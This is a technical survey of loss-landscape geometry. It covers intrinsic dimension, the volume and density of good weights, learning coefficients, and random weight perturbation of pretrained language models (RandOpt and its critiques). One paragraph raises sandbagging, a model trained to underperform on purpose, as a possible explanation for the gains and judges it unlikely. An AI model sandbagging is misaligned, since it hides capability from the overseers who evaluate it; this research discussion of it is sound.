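P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training changes only z, so the network's parameters can move only within a random d-dimensional slice through their starting point. Li and colleagues repeat the training with larger values of d until the network reaches 90 percent of the score of the best network trained without the restriction, and they call that d the intrinsic dimension.

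The introductory example in "Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group has to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. Any change that preserves all ten sums doesn't affect the loss, so the solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. A random slice with at least 10 dimensions almost certainly meets this set, and one with fewer almost certainly misses it. Similarly, in three-dimensional space, a random line almost always crosses a given plane but almost never meets a given line. For a flat solution set, the intrinsic dimension is therefore the number of conditions the weights have to satisfy.

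Li and colleagues applied the method to policies as well as image classifiers. They trained most of the policies with evolution strategies but used DQN for CartPole.

| Task | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 562 | 4 |
| CartPole (DQN) | about 163,000 | 25 |
| Humanoid | 166,673 | 700 |
| Pong, from pixels | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

Some Humanoid runs reached the threshold with only 400 adjustable numbers. If the good region were flat, as in the example with ten sums, an intrinsic dimension of 700 would leave about 166,000 free directions.

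The two pole-balancing tasks are nearly the same problem, yet their results differ by a factor of six. Li and colleagues suggest that the landscape is easier to search with evolution strategies than with DQN. DQN's network also has to predict future rewards, which may impose more conditions than choosing the right push. The measured figure depends on the training method as well as the task. It can also be too high, because training may fail to find a good policy that the slice contains.

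Larger networks seem to gain free directions almost as fast as they gain weights. Li and colleagues trained 20 networks of different sizes to classify handwritten digits. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that must reproduce a smaller network exactly. With 10 inputs, each extra hidden unit adds 12 weights but raises the upper and lower bounds on the intrinsic dimension by only 1 each.

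### Many free directions, little volume

Li and colleagues caution that they estimated the dimension of the solution set, not its volume. In the example with ten sums, the solution set has 990 free directions out of 1,000 but no volume, just as a plane has no volume in three-dimensional space. A random draw therefore has zero probability of getting all ten sums exactly right.

Allowing some error turns the plane into a thin slab, which has volume, though perhaps very little. Suppose a controller with 166,673 weights works whenever 700 of them are within 0.1 of zero, and the rest don't matter. If the weights are standard normal draws, each of the 700 has about an 8 percent chance of being that close to zero, and the chance that all of them are is about one in 10^769. With a tolerance of 0.01, it is about one in 10^1469. A random slice needs close to 700 dimensions in both cases, so the intrinsic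 dimension is nearly the same even though the densities differ by 700 orders of magnitude. Adding a million more weights that don't matter wouldn't change the density.

Solution density and intrinsic dimension are both related to the probability that a random slice of parameter space contains a good point. A slice with zero dimensions is just the random starting point, so its probability of containing a good point is the solution density. The intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions a slice needs for that probability to be nearly 1.

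Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, found that the success rate for image classifiers jumps from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of d. They explain the jump with a theorem about random slices, which puts the threshold at about D − w², where w measures how wide the good region looks from the starting weights. For a round patch of good directions that extends an angle α from its centre, w² is about D sin²α, so the threshold is about D cos²α.

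The Humanoid example shows how misleading a small intrinsic dimension can be. By this formula, a threshold of 700 out of 166,673 would mean that the patch extends about 86 degrees from its centre, making it nearly a hemisphere. In that many dimensions, it would still cover only about one direction in 10^154. A straight line from the starting weights in a random direction would almost never reach a good policy, no matter how far it went.

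The width w also depends on where the slice starts, because the same good region looks smaller from farther away. Larsen and colleagues found that taking a few steps of ordinary training before choosing the slice lowers the threshold. This may help explain why fine-tuning a pretrained model can work with few adjustable directions.

A high intrinsic dimension doesn't show that good weights are rare, either. Araya and colleagues formally define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random slice meets the solution set with probability 1, so every bounded set has the maximum intrinsic dimension. In three dimensions, a ball of radius 100 around the origin contains nearly every draw from a standard normal distribution, but a random plane could still miss it, so its intrinsic dimension is 3. They suggest a more practical version that requires only a high probability of meeting the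 set, which would give the ball an intrinsic dimension of 0.

A high density makes a low threshold likely. *LoRN* (2026) proves this for robot policies that turn random noise into actions. If a share p of the possible noise inputs improves on the original policy in a given situation, a random slice with r dimensions misses all of these inputs with probability at most (1 − p)^r, because the slice contains r independent random directions and all of them would have to miss. With p at 10 percent and r at 32, the probability is at most 3.4 percent. The argument also works for weights if only their direction matters, as in the linear cart-pole network. The reverse doesn't hold, because a slice can reach a region that random draws would never hit, as the slab shows.

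Other work uses slices only to make search more efficient. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Guide Exploration in Robot Policy Learning?* (2026) searches for robot policies in a slice that it keeps rebuilding from recent updates to the policy. Such a slice favors directions in which training has already improved the policy, so the number of dimensions it needs isn't evidence of how many a random slice would need.

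### The region around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a volume directly. Starting from a trained network with n weights, their basic method goes as follows:

1. Pick a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move the weights in that direction and find the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by more than a set amount.
3. Repeat this for many directions and average the values of rⁿ.
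4. Multiply the average by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

They measure the change in behaviour with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks assign to the possible outputs. The usual limit is an average of 0.01 nats, a very small difference. To get a probability instead of a volume, they add up the density of the starting distribution along each direction.

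This is difficult because a small increase in r makes rⁿ much larger. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which the region extends 10 percent farther counts about 10^41 times as much. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions might extend 10 units from its centre along half of its axes and 1 unit along the other half. Nearly every random direction reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4, but a ball with that radius has only about 1/10^352 of the ellipsoid's volume. The rest of the volume lies in directions where the ellipsoid extends farther, and these are so rare that a sample of any practical size misses them.

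Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling. They sample flat directions, in which behaviour changes slowly, more often than chance would, then divide each result by a factor that corrects for the oversampling. In the ellipsoid, stretching the sampled directions tenfold along the long axes would remove the error, so a single direction would give the exact volume. For large networks, they calculate how much to stretch each direction from the squared gradients that Adam, a common optimisation algorithm, records during training.

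The estimates are probably still too low. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m, so when two versions of the method disagree by thousands of orders of magnitude, the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits of selection, compared with fewer than 20 for random search's median score on Frostbite.

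This figure covers only networks that behave almost exactly like Pythia and that lie on an unbroken straight line of such networks from the trained weights, so it isn't the probability of drawing a language model as good as Pythia. It leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere. For example, reordering the Atari network's 512 hidden units gives more than 10^1166 networks with the same behaviour. Copies of this kind would hardly affect an exponent in the hundreds of millions. Networks that perform equally well but behave differently could add much more, but the method can't find them.

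Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) use the basic version of the method in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, with 500 directions per network and a limit on the training loss. They acknowledge that it measures only what straight lines can reach and that one lucky direction can make a small region look large. They argue that it can still rank regions, because the differences between the regions they compared were larger than the errors. They add that a type of solution can fill a lot of space if it has enough small regions.

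None of these volume estimates concerns a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Scherlis and Belrose tested two image classifiers and Pythia, while Fan and colleagues tested classifiers and networks that learn modular arithmetic. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates how much good volume lies at a fixed distance from a trained network, again for classifiers. Lehman and colleagues came closest for policies when they added noise to trained Humanoid networks, but they tested a single noise level and didn't look for the edge of the good region. To find that edge, one would replace the limit on behaviour with a minimum return and run enough episodes at each step to average out luck.

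A method that covers the whole parameter space would come closer to measuring solution density. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses Wang–Landau sampling, a technique from physics. A random walk moves through the weight settings, and each visit to a score reduces the chance of returning to it. Once the walk visits all scores about equally, the total reduction applied to each score shows how common that score is. The classifiers studied have weights that can take only two values, so the number of settings is finite and each score's share is well defined. The same approach could in principle work for policies, with return in place of accuracy.

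### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the volume of good weights changes as the standard becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a trained network whose loss is within ε of the trained network's loss, assuming that this loss is the lowest in the neighbourhood. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) presents as a measure of a network's complexity. The constant c sets the overall size, and m is a whole number, often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out.

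Two losses with two weights each show what λ measures. The loss w₁² + w₂² is zero only when both weights are zero, and it is below ε inside a circle of radius √ε. The circle's area is πε, so λ is 1. The loss w₁²·w₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its solutions form a cross. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is below ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ is ½ and m is 2. The table gives these areas as shares of the square from −1 to 1.

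| ε | Share for w₁² + w₂² | Share for w₁²·w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The exact solutions have zero area in both cases, but near-solutions are far more common around the cross, and the ratio between the two cases grows as ε falls.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that multiplying the tolerance by some factor multiplies the volume by that factor to the power λ. Leaving the logarithm aside, halving the tolerance therefore requires λ more bits of selection. If every direction matters, λ is half the number of weights. If the solutions form a smooth surface, λ is usually half the number of directions that lead off it, as *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) explains. With a squared-error loss, the example with ten sums has a λ of 5, half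 its intrinsic dimension.

Scherlis and Belrose found that their volume estimates for Pythia grow as a power of the limit on behaviour, with an exponent of about half the number of weights. Estimates of λ from the training loss are usually lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest the difference comes from comparing behaviour instead of loss, or from their Gaussian distribution, which limits how much a flat direction can add to the volume.

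The value of λ alone doesn't determine the volume or the solution density, because c can be any positive number. Multiplying the loss w₁² + w₂² by 100 leaves λ at 1 but cuts the area at every small ε to a hundredth. The sampling distribution also affects c. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines V(ε) as the probability that the sampling distribution gives to the region, and λ is the same for any smooth distribution that is positive at the solutions. This makes λ easier to compare between experiments than a solution density.

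*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) applies λ to policies. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's expected return and the best possible expected return. The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 open cells, and a deep convolutional network chooses its moves. During training, the cheese is in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else.

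To estimate λ, they let the weights drift randomly near those of the trained network, with a pull toward low regret, and measured how much the regret rose on average. Training tended to pause at certain policies before moving on. The table gives the average λ over 25 training runs for three of these policies.

| Policy | Average λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it observes | 28 | 6 |
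| Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

If the scaling law holds at these tolerances, halving the extra regret allowed shrinks the volume by a factor of about 10^99 around the last policy, but only about 360 million around the first. The weights that produce the best policy therefore have to meet many more conditions. These figures don't give the volume around any policy at a particular tolerance, because Elliott and colleagues estimated λ but not c.

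They also found that λ gradually fell late in training, although the policy hardly changed. Different weights can therefore produce nearly the same policy but have different values of λ, so a single estimate describes one part of parameter space and not the policy as a whole.

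## Random changes to the weights of pretrained language models

Random guessing is practical when it starts from a language model that training has already made competent, although the volume estimate for Pythia 31M suggests that guessing all the weights from scratch is hopeless. Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of language models that had learned from large amounts of text (pretraining) and, in most cases, from examples of following instructions. For the largest model they tested, more than half of the noisy copies did at least as well as the original on two mathematics tasks.

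### Density around a trained centre

Gan and Isola write their narrower solution density, for a pretrained model with weights θ, as

δ(m) = P(s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m).

Here s is the score on a task, m is a margin, and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, drawn independently for each weight and added to it. The pretrained neighbourhood is the set of networks this noise can produce.

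A success requires only a small improvement on the skills θ gained in pretraining, and the neighbourhood is a tiny part of parameter space. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, whose initial values had a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise is a twentieth as wide in every dimension, so a random initialization would land in a region of this size about once in 20^7,000,000,000 tries. Even if every network in the neighbourhood were excellent, together they would add almost nothing to the density of good language models in the whole space.

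Because the threshold rises with the original model's score, the neighbours of a weak model can count as good and still be weak. If the original already has a perfect score, the density is zero for any positive margin, however good its neighbours are.

Gan and Isola measured the density in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0 to 64 percent on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and from 8 to 60 percent on Countdown. The share that beat the original by a given margin, such as 5 points, also rose with model size.

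The shares at a margin of zero are hard to interpret because a change that has no effect on the answers ties with the original model and counts as a success. For the density measurements, the models also picked each token at random according to its predicted probability, so even an unchanged model would match or beat its earlier score about half the time. The results at positive margins are better evidence, although luck can produce some of those gains.

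The noise in the experiments also differed from the noise in the definition. Gan and Isola explain in a correction that their code reused the same random numbers for all weight matrices of the same shape, which restricts the draws to a set with zero volume in the full space. The mistake probably made little difference, since in a check on Countdown, a method based on the guesses reached 54.0 percent with the shared noise and 55.6 percent with independent noise.

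### What pretraining contributes

Gan and Isola tried the same kind of guessing around untrained weights, and accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. Guessing also failed to improve a pretrained GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights. On Countdown, large gains began with pretrained models of around 1.5 billion weights.

To find out what pretraining changes, they built a much smaller example. A network reads part of a curve, predicts the next value, and extends the curve by feeding its predictions back in. The test was to continue a given straight line. They made 1,000 noisy copies of the network after each of three kinds of pretraining:

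- **None.** Small noise barely changed the network's output. Larger noise changed it, but no copy continued the line well.
- **A mixture of curves**, including sine waves, straight lines and square waves. The copies continued the line in many different ways, and some of them followed it closely.
- **Straight lines only.** The original network was already almost perfect, so guessing could not improve it.

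The density of improvements was therefore high only after pretraining on varied curves. It was low for the untrained network because no nearby weights performed well, and low for the network trained on lines because it had no room to improve. One needs to know the original score to tell which of these reasons explains a low δ(m).

Gan and Isola suggest that variety matters in language models for the same reason. Pretraining finds weights that do well on average over many kinds of text, but these may not be the best for any one task. They leave open whether this explains why improvements are common near the weights of large models.

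### Why so many directions can help

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that the score curves strongly in only a few directions, and that the number of these directions doesn't grow in proportion to the number of weights. This would explain why many different random changes can improve a model, since they would overlap in the few directions that matter and differ in the rest. The idea resembles the low intrinsic dimension that Li and colleagues found, but it concerns curvature.

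Liang and colleagues' evidence is indirect, because they did not measure the curvatures. When they fine-tuned models with fixed settings, the training score often rose, peaked and then fell, both with evolution strategies and with GRPO. They reproduced this pattern in a simple model with 128 directions, 16 of which curve 20 times as strongly as the others. In that model, fast progress along the steep directions first raises the score, then random drift slowly builds up along the flat ones and lowers it. They also found that small samples of random changes were enough to find improvements in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

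A short calculation shows why the number of weights may not matter. Let |g| be the steepness of the score at the centre, and let T be the total downward curvature, added up over all directions. Noise of width σ changes the score in two ways. The slope adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ|g|, and the curvature subtracts about σ²T/2. If enough directions contribute for the curvature's effect to be nearly constant, the share of changes that raise the score is about

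Φ(−σT / 2|g|),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. If σT/|g| is 0.5, the share is 40 percent. Adding a billion flat directions changes neither T nor |g|, so the share stays the same.

The formula also predicts that improvements become rare as the centre gets better. If training cuts the slope to a tenth and leaves the curvature unchanged, the share of improvements drops from 40 percent to 0.6 percent. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* reports this kind of decline in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, trained on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles. Before training, more noise widened the spread of scores but hardly changed their average. After 100 rounds of evolution strategies, more noise consistently lowered the scores. After 500 rounds on Sudoku, copies with the usual noise of 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the centre.

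For much of the training, none of the 30 noisy copies in a round beat the centre, yet the centre kept improving. Some copies scored closer to the centre than others, which still indicated which directions were better, and the method averaged that information over all 30. Training can therefore still work when the density at a given noise level is zero. Some copies did beat the centre when the noise was a quarter of its usual level or less, but training with such small noise made much less progress.

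With downward curvature, the formula never gives a share above one half, so the 60 and 64 percent that Gan and Isola found for their largest model must involve upward curvature, ties or luck. They favour upward curvature and describe large models as sitting in a "valley" of accuracy, with more accurate weights nearby.

### Guessing 5,000 networks and letting 50 vote

Gan and Isola turned the guesses into a training method called RandOpt:

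1. Make 5,000 copies of the pretrained model, each with its own random noise, at a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Test every copy on the same 200 training problems.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all 50 and return their most common answer.

No copy depends on another's score, so all 5,000 can run at once. A search with 200 processors and only 2,000 copies took 3.2 minutes and reached 70 percent on Countdown.

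The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of RandOpt with that of evolution strategies and two policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, at equal training compute. MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems, and MBPP of short programming tasks.

| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
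| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct, MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B base, MBPP | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |

RandOpt often did best, but the comparison favours it. It votes over 50 answers to each question, while the other methods answer once, as Gan and Isola acknowledge. On Countdown with OLMo-3 7B Instruct, RandOpt scored 85.0 percent and PPO 69.0 percent. When the trained models also voted over 50 answers, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies all reached about 79 percent. Some baselines were also weak. On Countdown with Llama, PPO and GRPO scored slightly below the original model.

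Part of the improvement was in how the models formatted their answers. Strict grading rejects a correct GSM8K answer if it doesn't come after the required symbols. Under strict grading, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to 86.7 percent. Fixing the format of answers that were already right contributed 19.0 points, and solving problems that the original model got wrong contributed 12.3. RandOpt also turned 0.7 percent of the answers from right to wrong, so the original model scored about 56 percent. The table gives the original model 79.8 percent, apparently under more lenient grading, which leaves a gain of only about 7 points. GRPO's gains also came largely from formatting.

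Another possibility is that noise undoes training that taught the model to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely because RandOpt also improved the OLMo-3 base model, whose training data and methods are public and include no training to underperform.

Gan and Isola describe the improved copies as specialists. They tested 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and measured how strongly the copies' rankings on different tasks correlated. They define discordance as 1 minus the average correlation, so a value near 1 means that success on one task barely predicts success on the others. Discordance rose with model size.

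But measurement noise has the same effect. If the copies' scores differed only by luck, their rankings would be unrelated and the discordance would be about 1. Relative scores also varied less among copies of the larger models, so luck may account for more of their variation. Testing the same copies twice, on different problems from one task, would show how much of the specialisation is real.

### The same gains from a frozen model

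Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then asked whether those gains depend on the weights. They ran the published code with OLMo-3 7B Instruct, and scores rose on all seven tasks, including by 25.2 points on Countdown and 19.0 on MATH-500.

They first restricted the noise to smaller parts of the model. On Countdown, noise in all the weights raised accuracy from 66.6 to 90.8 percent. Noise in a single component of the first layer gave at least 85 percent of that gain.

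Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the model's outputs instead. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. They drew one random number per token and added it to that token's logit, and the model then chose the token with the highest total. They kept each set of numbers the same for every step and every question, so it defined a fixed policy that slightly favored some tokens over others. They tested many sets, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote, as in RandOpt.

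With 1,000 guesses each, adding random logit biases to the frozen model raised MATH-500 accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7 percent. Weight noise reached 80.7 percent with 5,000 guesses. The table compares the methods on OLMo-3 7B Instruct. "Sampling" is a vote over 50 answers from the original model, with ordinary random token choices and no selection.

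| Task | Original | Weight noise, 5,000 guesses | Logit bias, 1,000 guesses | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MBPP | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

The evidence that logit bias matches weight noise is stronger than the evidence that it does better on MATH-500. In a further comparison with the original prompts and 5,000 guesses for both methods, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method was better on three of the other six.

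Much of the gain comes from voting, which can raise accuracy even if none of the voters is better than the original model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 14 wrong answers, so that each comes up 5 percent of the time. In a vote of 50, the correct answer gets about 15 votes and each wrong one gets two or three, so the correct answer almost always wins.

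Selection matters more when the original model is weak. On Countdown with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion weights, sampling and voting reached 24.9 percent, selected weight noise reached 33.2 percent, and selected logit biases reached 40.4 percent. Selection works only if each voter keeps the same random change from one question to the next. Ordinary sampling draws new randomness each time, so a high score on the 200 training problems doesn't carry over to new ones.

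Dufour and colleagues also argue that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits. At the usual noise level, a linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7 percent of the token choices that the noise changed. The shift depends on the question, so this result doesn't show that weight noise works like a fixed logit bias. A useful fine-tuning update could also be small enough for the approximation to hold.

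Dufour and colleagues' main result is that a model with no changed weights can produce the same gains as RandOpt, so RandOpt's success does not show that the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights is full of task experts. The result does not refute the measurements of δ(m), which involve neither selection nor voting. Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure may still exist around the pretrained weights, and that models with more than 7 billion weights, which they did not test, may behave differently.

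Adding a bias to each output logit is also a small change to a network. The biases slightly enlarge the parameter space, and choosing them at random while the other weights stay frozen samples the part of that space where only the biases vary. Improvements may be common there too. If so, random search can find them by changing which tokens the model prefers, without changing how it works through a problem.

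### How good are the individual guesses?

The density claim is about single networks, so the best test is how well single networks do on new problems. On 200 Countdown problems not used for selection, the original OLMo-3 7B Instruct model scored 67.7 percent. Randomly chosen noisy copies averaged 69.4 percent, and copies ranked in the top 50 during selection averaged 69.7 percent. The average noisy copy was therefore slightly better than the original, and the selected copies were hardly better than the randomly chosen ones. This supports the claim that many nearby networks are slightly better than the original, but not that many are experts.

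Selection scores greatly overstate the improvement. The best single copy gained 11 points on the problems used to choose it but only 2.4 on new ones. Luck alone could produce such a gap. If 2,000 equally good copies had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 10 points above the average.

Dufour and colleagues also found that the selected changes pointed in no common direction, and took this as evidence against a coherent region of experts. But this test would give the same result under the geometry that Liang and colleagues propose. If two changes to a model with 7 billion weights both moved three standard deviations the same way in each of 100 important directions, the cosine of the angle between them would still be only about 0.0000001.

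Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, tried to find one good network instead of combining the votes of 50. They searched a random 64-dimensional slice around the pretrained weights and also varied the size of the change. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to predict the scores of untested points, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and then tests a promising point. The table compares the network it found after 200 tests with the results of 1,000 independent guesses. All figures are average percentage accuracies on new problems.

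| Qwen2.5 model and task | Original | Best of 1,000 guesses | Bayesian optimisation | Vote of the best 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Countdown | 12.2 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 36.0 |
| 3B, Countdown | 15.5 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 50.1 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 61.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 53.6 |

On Countdown with the larger model, the best guess gained about 3 points and the vote gained about 35. On MATH-500, the best guess did slightly worse than the original, but the vote gained more than 12 points. RandOpt's gains are therefore a poor measure of how much the individual networks improved.

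Bayesian optimisation matched or slightly outperformed guessing while using a fifth as many tests, but it was more likely to find networks that did well only on the selection problems. In one run on GSM8K, accuracy on new problems stopped rising when the selection score reached about 80 percent, even though the selection score kept rising to 88 percent. Using 1,000 selection problems instead of 200 improved the results.

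Some single networks score much better than the original model. One of ten searches on Countdown with the 3-billion-weight model found a network that scored 34.5 percent on new problems, more than double the original's score. Cendra and colleagues did not find the region containing that network again in later runs, even when they searched the same slice. Gan and Isola also trained a single model on the answers of 50 RandOpt voters. For the 1.5-billion-weight model on GSM8K, it scored 74.9 percent, close to the vote's 76.4 percent and far above the original's 58.8 percent. That network came from further training, so it doesn't show how common such networks are among random guesses.

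*Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (Lžičař) makes the related point that a high density of experts doesn't guarantee that they are easy to find. The audit compared ordinary selected guesses with searches restricted to a few fixed directions, using Countdown and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. When networks had to be chosen before the final test, the restricted searches won two of four comparisons and lost the other two. Choosing networks by their test scores gave better results, but that isn't possible in practice. The candidates included good networks that the selection rule often missed.

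### Where substantial improvements occur

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used a stricter definition of an expert in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They drew 300 noisy copies of a model at each of several noise levels, kept the 20 highest-scoring ones, and retested them on 64 new problems. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points.

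On GSM8K, 12 of 18 models yielded experts. Averaged over all 18, about 4 of the 20 finalists qualified. That is about 4 of the 300 copies, which suggests a density of at least about 1.3 percent at the best noise level. The true figure could be higher, because the other 280 copies were not retested. Chance also affects the count, since 10 percentage points is only six or seven problems out of 64.

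Gröger and colleagues compared these experts with a "shift adapter", a fine-tuning method that learns one vector per layer and adds it to the model's internal state for every input. The experts and the adapter had 1.36 times as many additional solved problems in common as chance would predict. A new adapter trained on an expert's answers kept 48 percent of the improvement on separate problems. Some of the gains on GSM8K therefore come from the individual networks and do not depend on voting.

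The shift adapter could also explain why the density varies between behaviours. Across 17 tasks it was as accurate as a standard fine-tuning method, although it changes the model in the same way for every question. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already has most of the necessary abilities and that a shift in a suitable direction is enough to bring them out. Random noise should then find an expert more often for behaviours that a wide range of shifts can bring out.

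To test this, they trained adapters for nine behaviours, such as answering in French, copying the input or writing in bullet points. They scaled and rotated each learned push and measured the range over which it kept at least half of its effect. Random search found experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. It found them for none of the quarter of combinations with the narrowest ranges and 17 percent of the quarter with the widest. Across the 72 combinations from the eight models with at least one expert, the rank correlation between range width and the share of finalists that were experts was 0.43. Across all 18 models it was 0.27.

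The correlation supports the explanation only moderately, because it rests on 12 successes, several of them in the same model. Gröger and colleagues also measured the width by changing the model's internal states but searched for experts by changing its weights, so the correlation is between measurements in two different spaces. The failures are also evidence, because random search found no expert in any of the 18 models for the three styles with the narrowest ranges: answering in French, like a pirate and as a grumpy critic.

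## From the share of good policies to a prior over policies

Two policies can earn the same return in training and behave differently elsewhere. Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation therefore requires knowing both the solution density and how that probability is divided among the policies that pass.

### Conditioning on return

Suppose one draws weights at random and discards every draw whose return falls below s. For a policy π that passes, the probability among the remaining draws is

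P(π | return ≥ s) = P(π) / p(s),

where P(π) is its prior probability and p(s) is the solution density. For a policy that fails, it is zero. Discarding the failures scales up all the other policies by the same factor, so it never changes the ratio between two policies that pass. If luck affects the return, one also has to multiply each P(π) by that policy's chance of passing.

For example, if 3 percent of draws succeed and one crude rule accounts for 2.4 of those 3 percentage points, 80 percent of successful draws follow that rule.

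Valle Pérez and colleagues use the same formula for classifiers, with perfect accuracy on the training examples in place of a high return. They combine it with a theorem that limits the errors on new examples. Let P(U) be the total prior probability of the functions that fit all m training examples, and let ε be the average error of functions drawn from that set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

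−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

P(U) is the classifier's counterpart of solution density. The theorem requires only independent examples with a right-or-wrong outcome, so it also covers policies that either complete or fail each of m randomly chosen game levels. If m is 1,000 and one random policy in a million completes every level, those policies fail on average at most 2.4 percent of new levels, at 95 percent confidence. A higher density gives a tighter guarantee, but only for new levels from the same source. On other kinds of levels, performance depends on which successful policy one draws.

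### The bias toward simple functions

To estimate the prior for their small classifier, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up many times. With seven yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, so if all of them were equally likely, ten billion samples would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed the curve 1/(88.7r), which gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights made very little difference.

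The common functions were simple, in that a standard compression method could greatly shorten each one's list of 128 answers. Functions with short logical formulas were also more common. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs. Theorems from algorithmic information theory limit how probable a complex function can be, but they don't prove that a given network is biased toward simple functions.

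The chance of drawing a given kind of function depends on how many functions of that kind there are and how probable each one is. Complex functions are far more numerous than simple ones, so a substantial share of draws can be complex even when each simple function is much more probable than each complex one. If the fitted curve holds beyond the sampled range, the million most common functions have about 16 percent of the probability, and functions less common than roughly the 10^19th have half.

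The bias also depends on the architecture, as Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found by giving random weights to many kinds of network. They evaluated each network on a grid of input points and broke the result down into waves. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by strength:

c(f) = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A function with a strength of 3 at frequency 1 and a strength of 1 at frequency 5 has a complexity of 2. Smooth functions have low values, and functions that change rapidly between nearby inputs have high ones.

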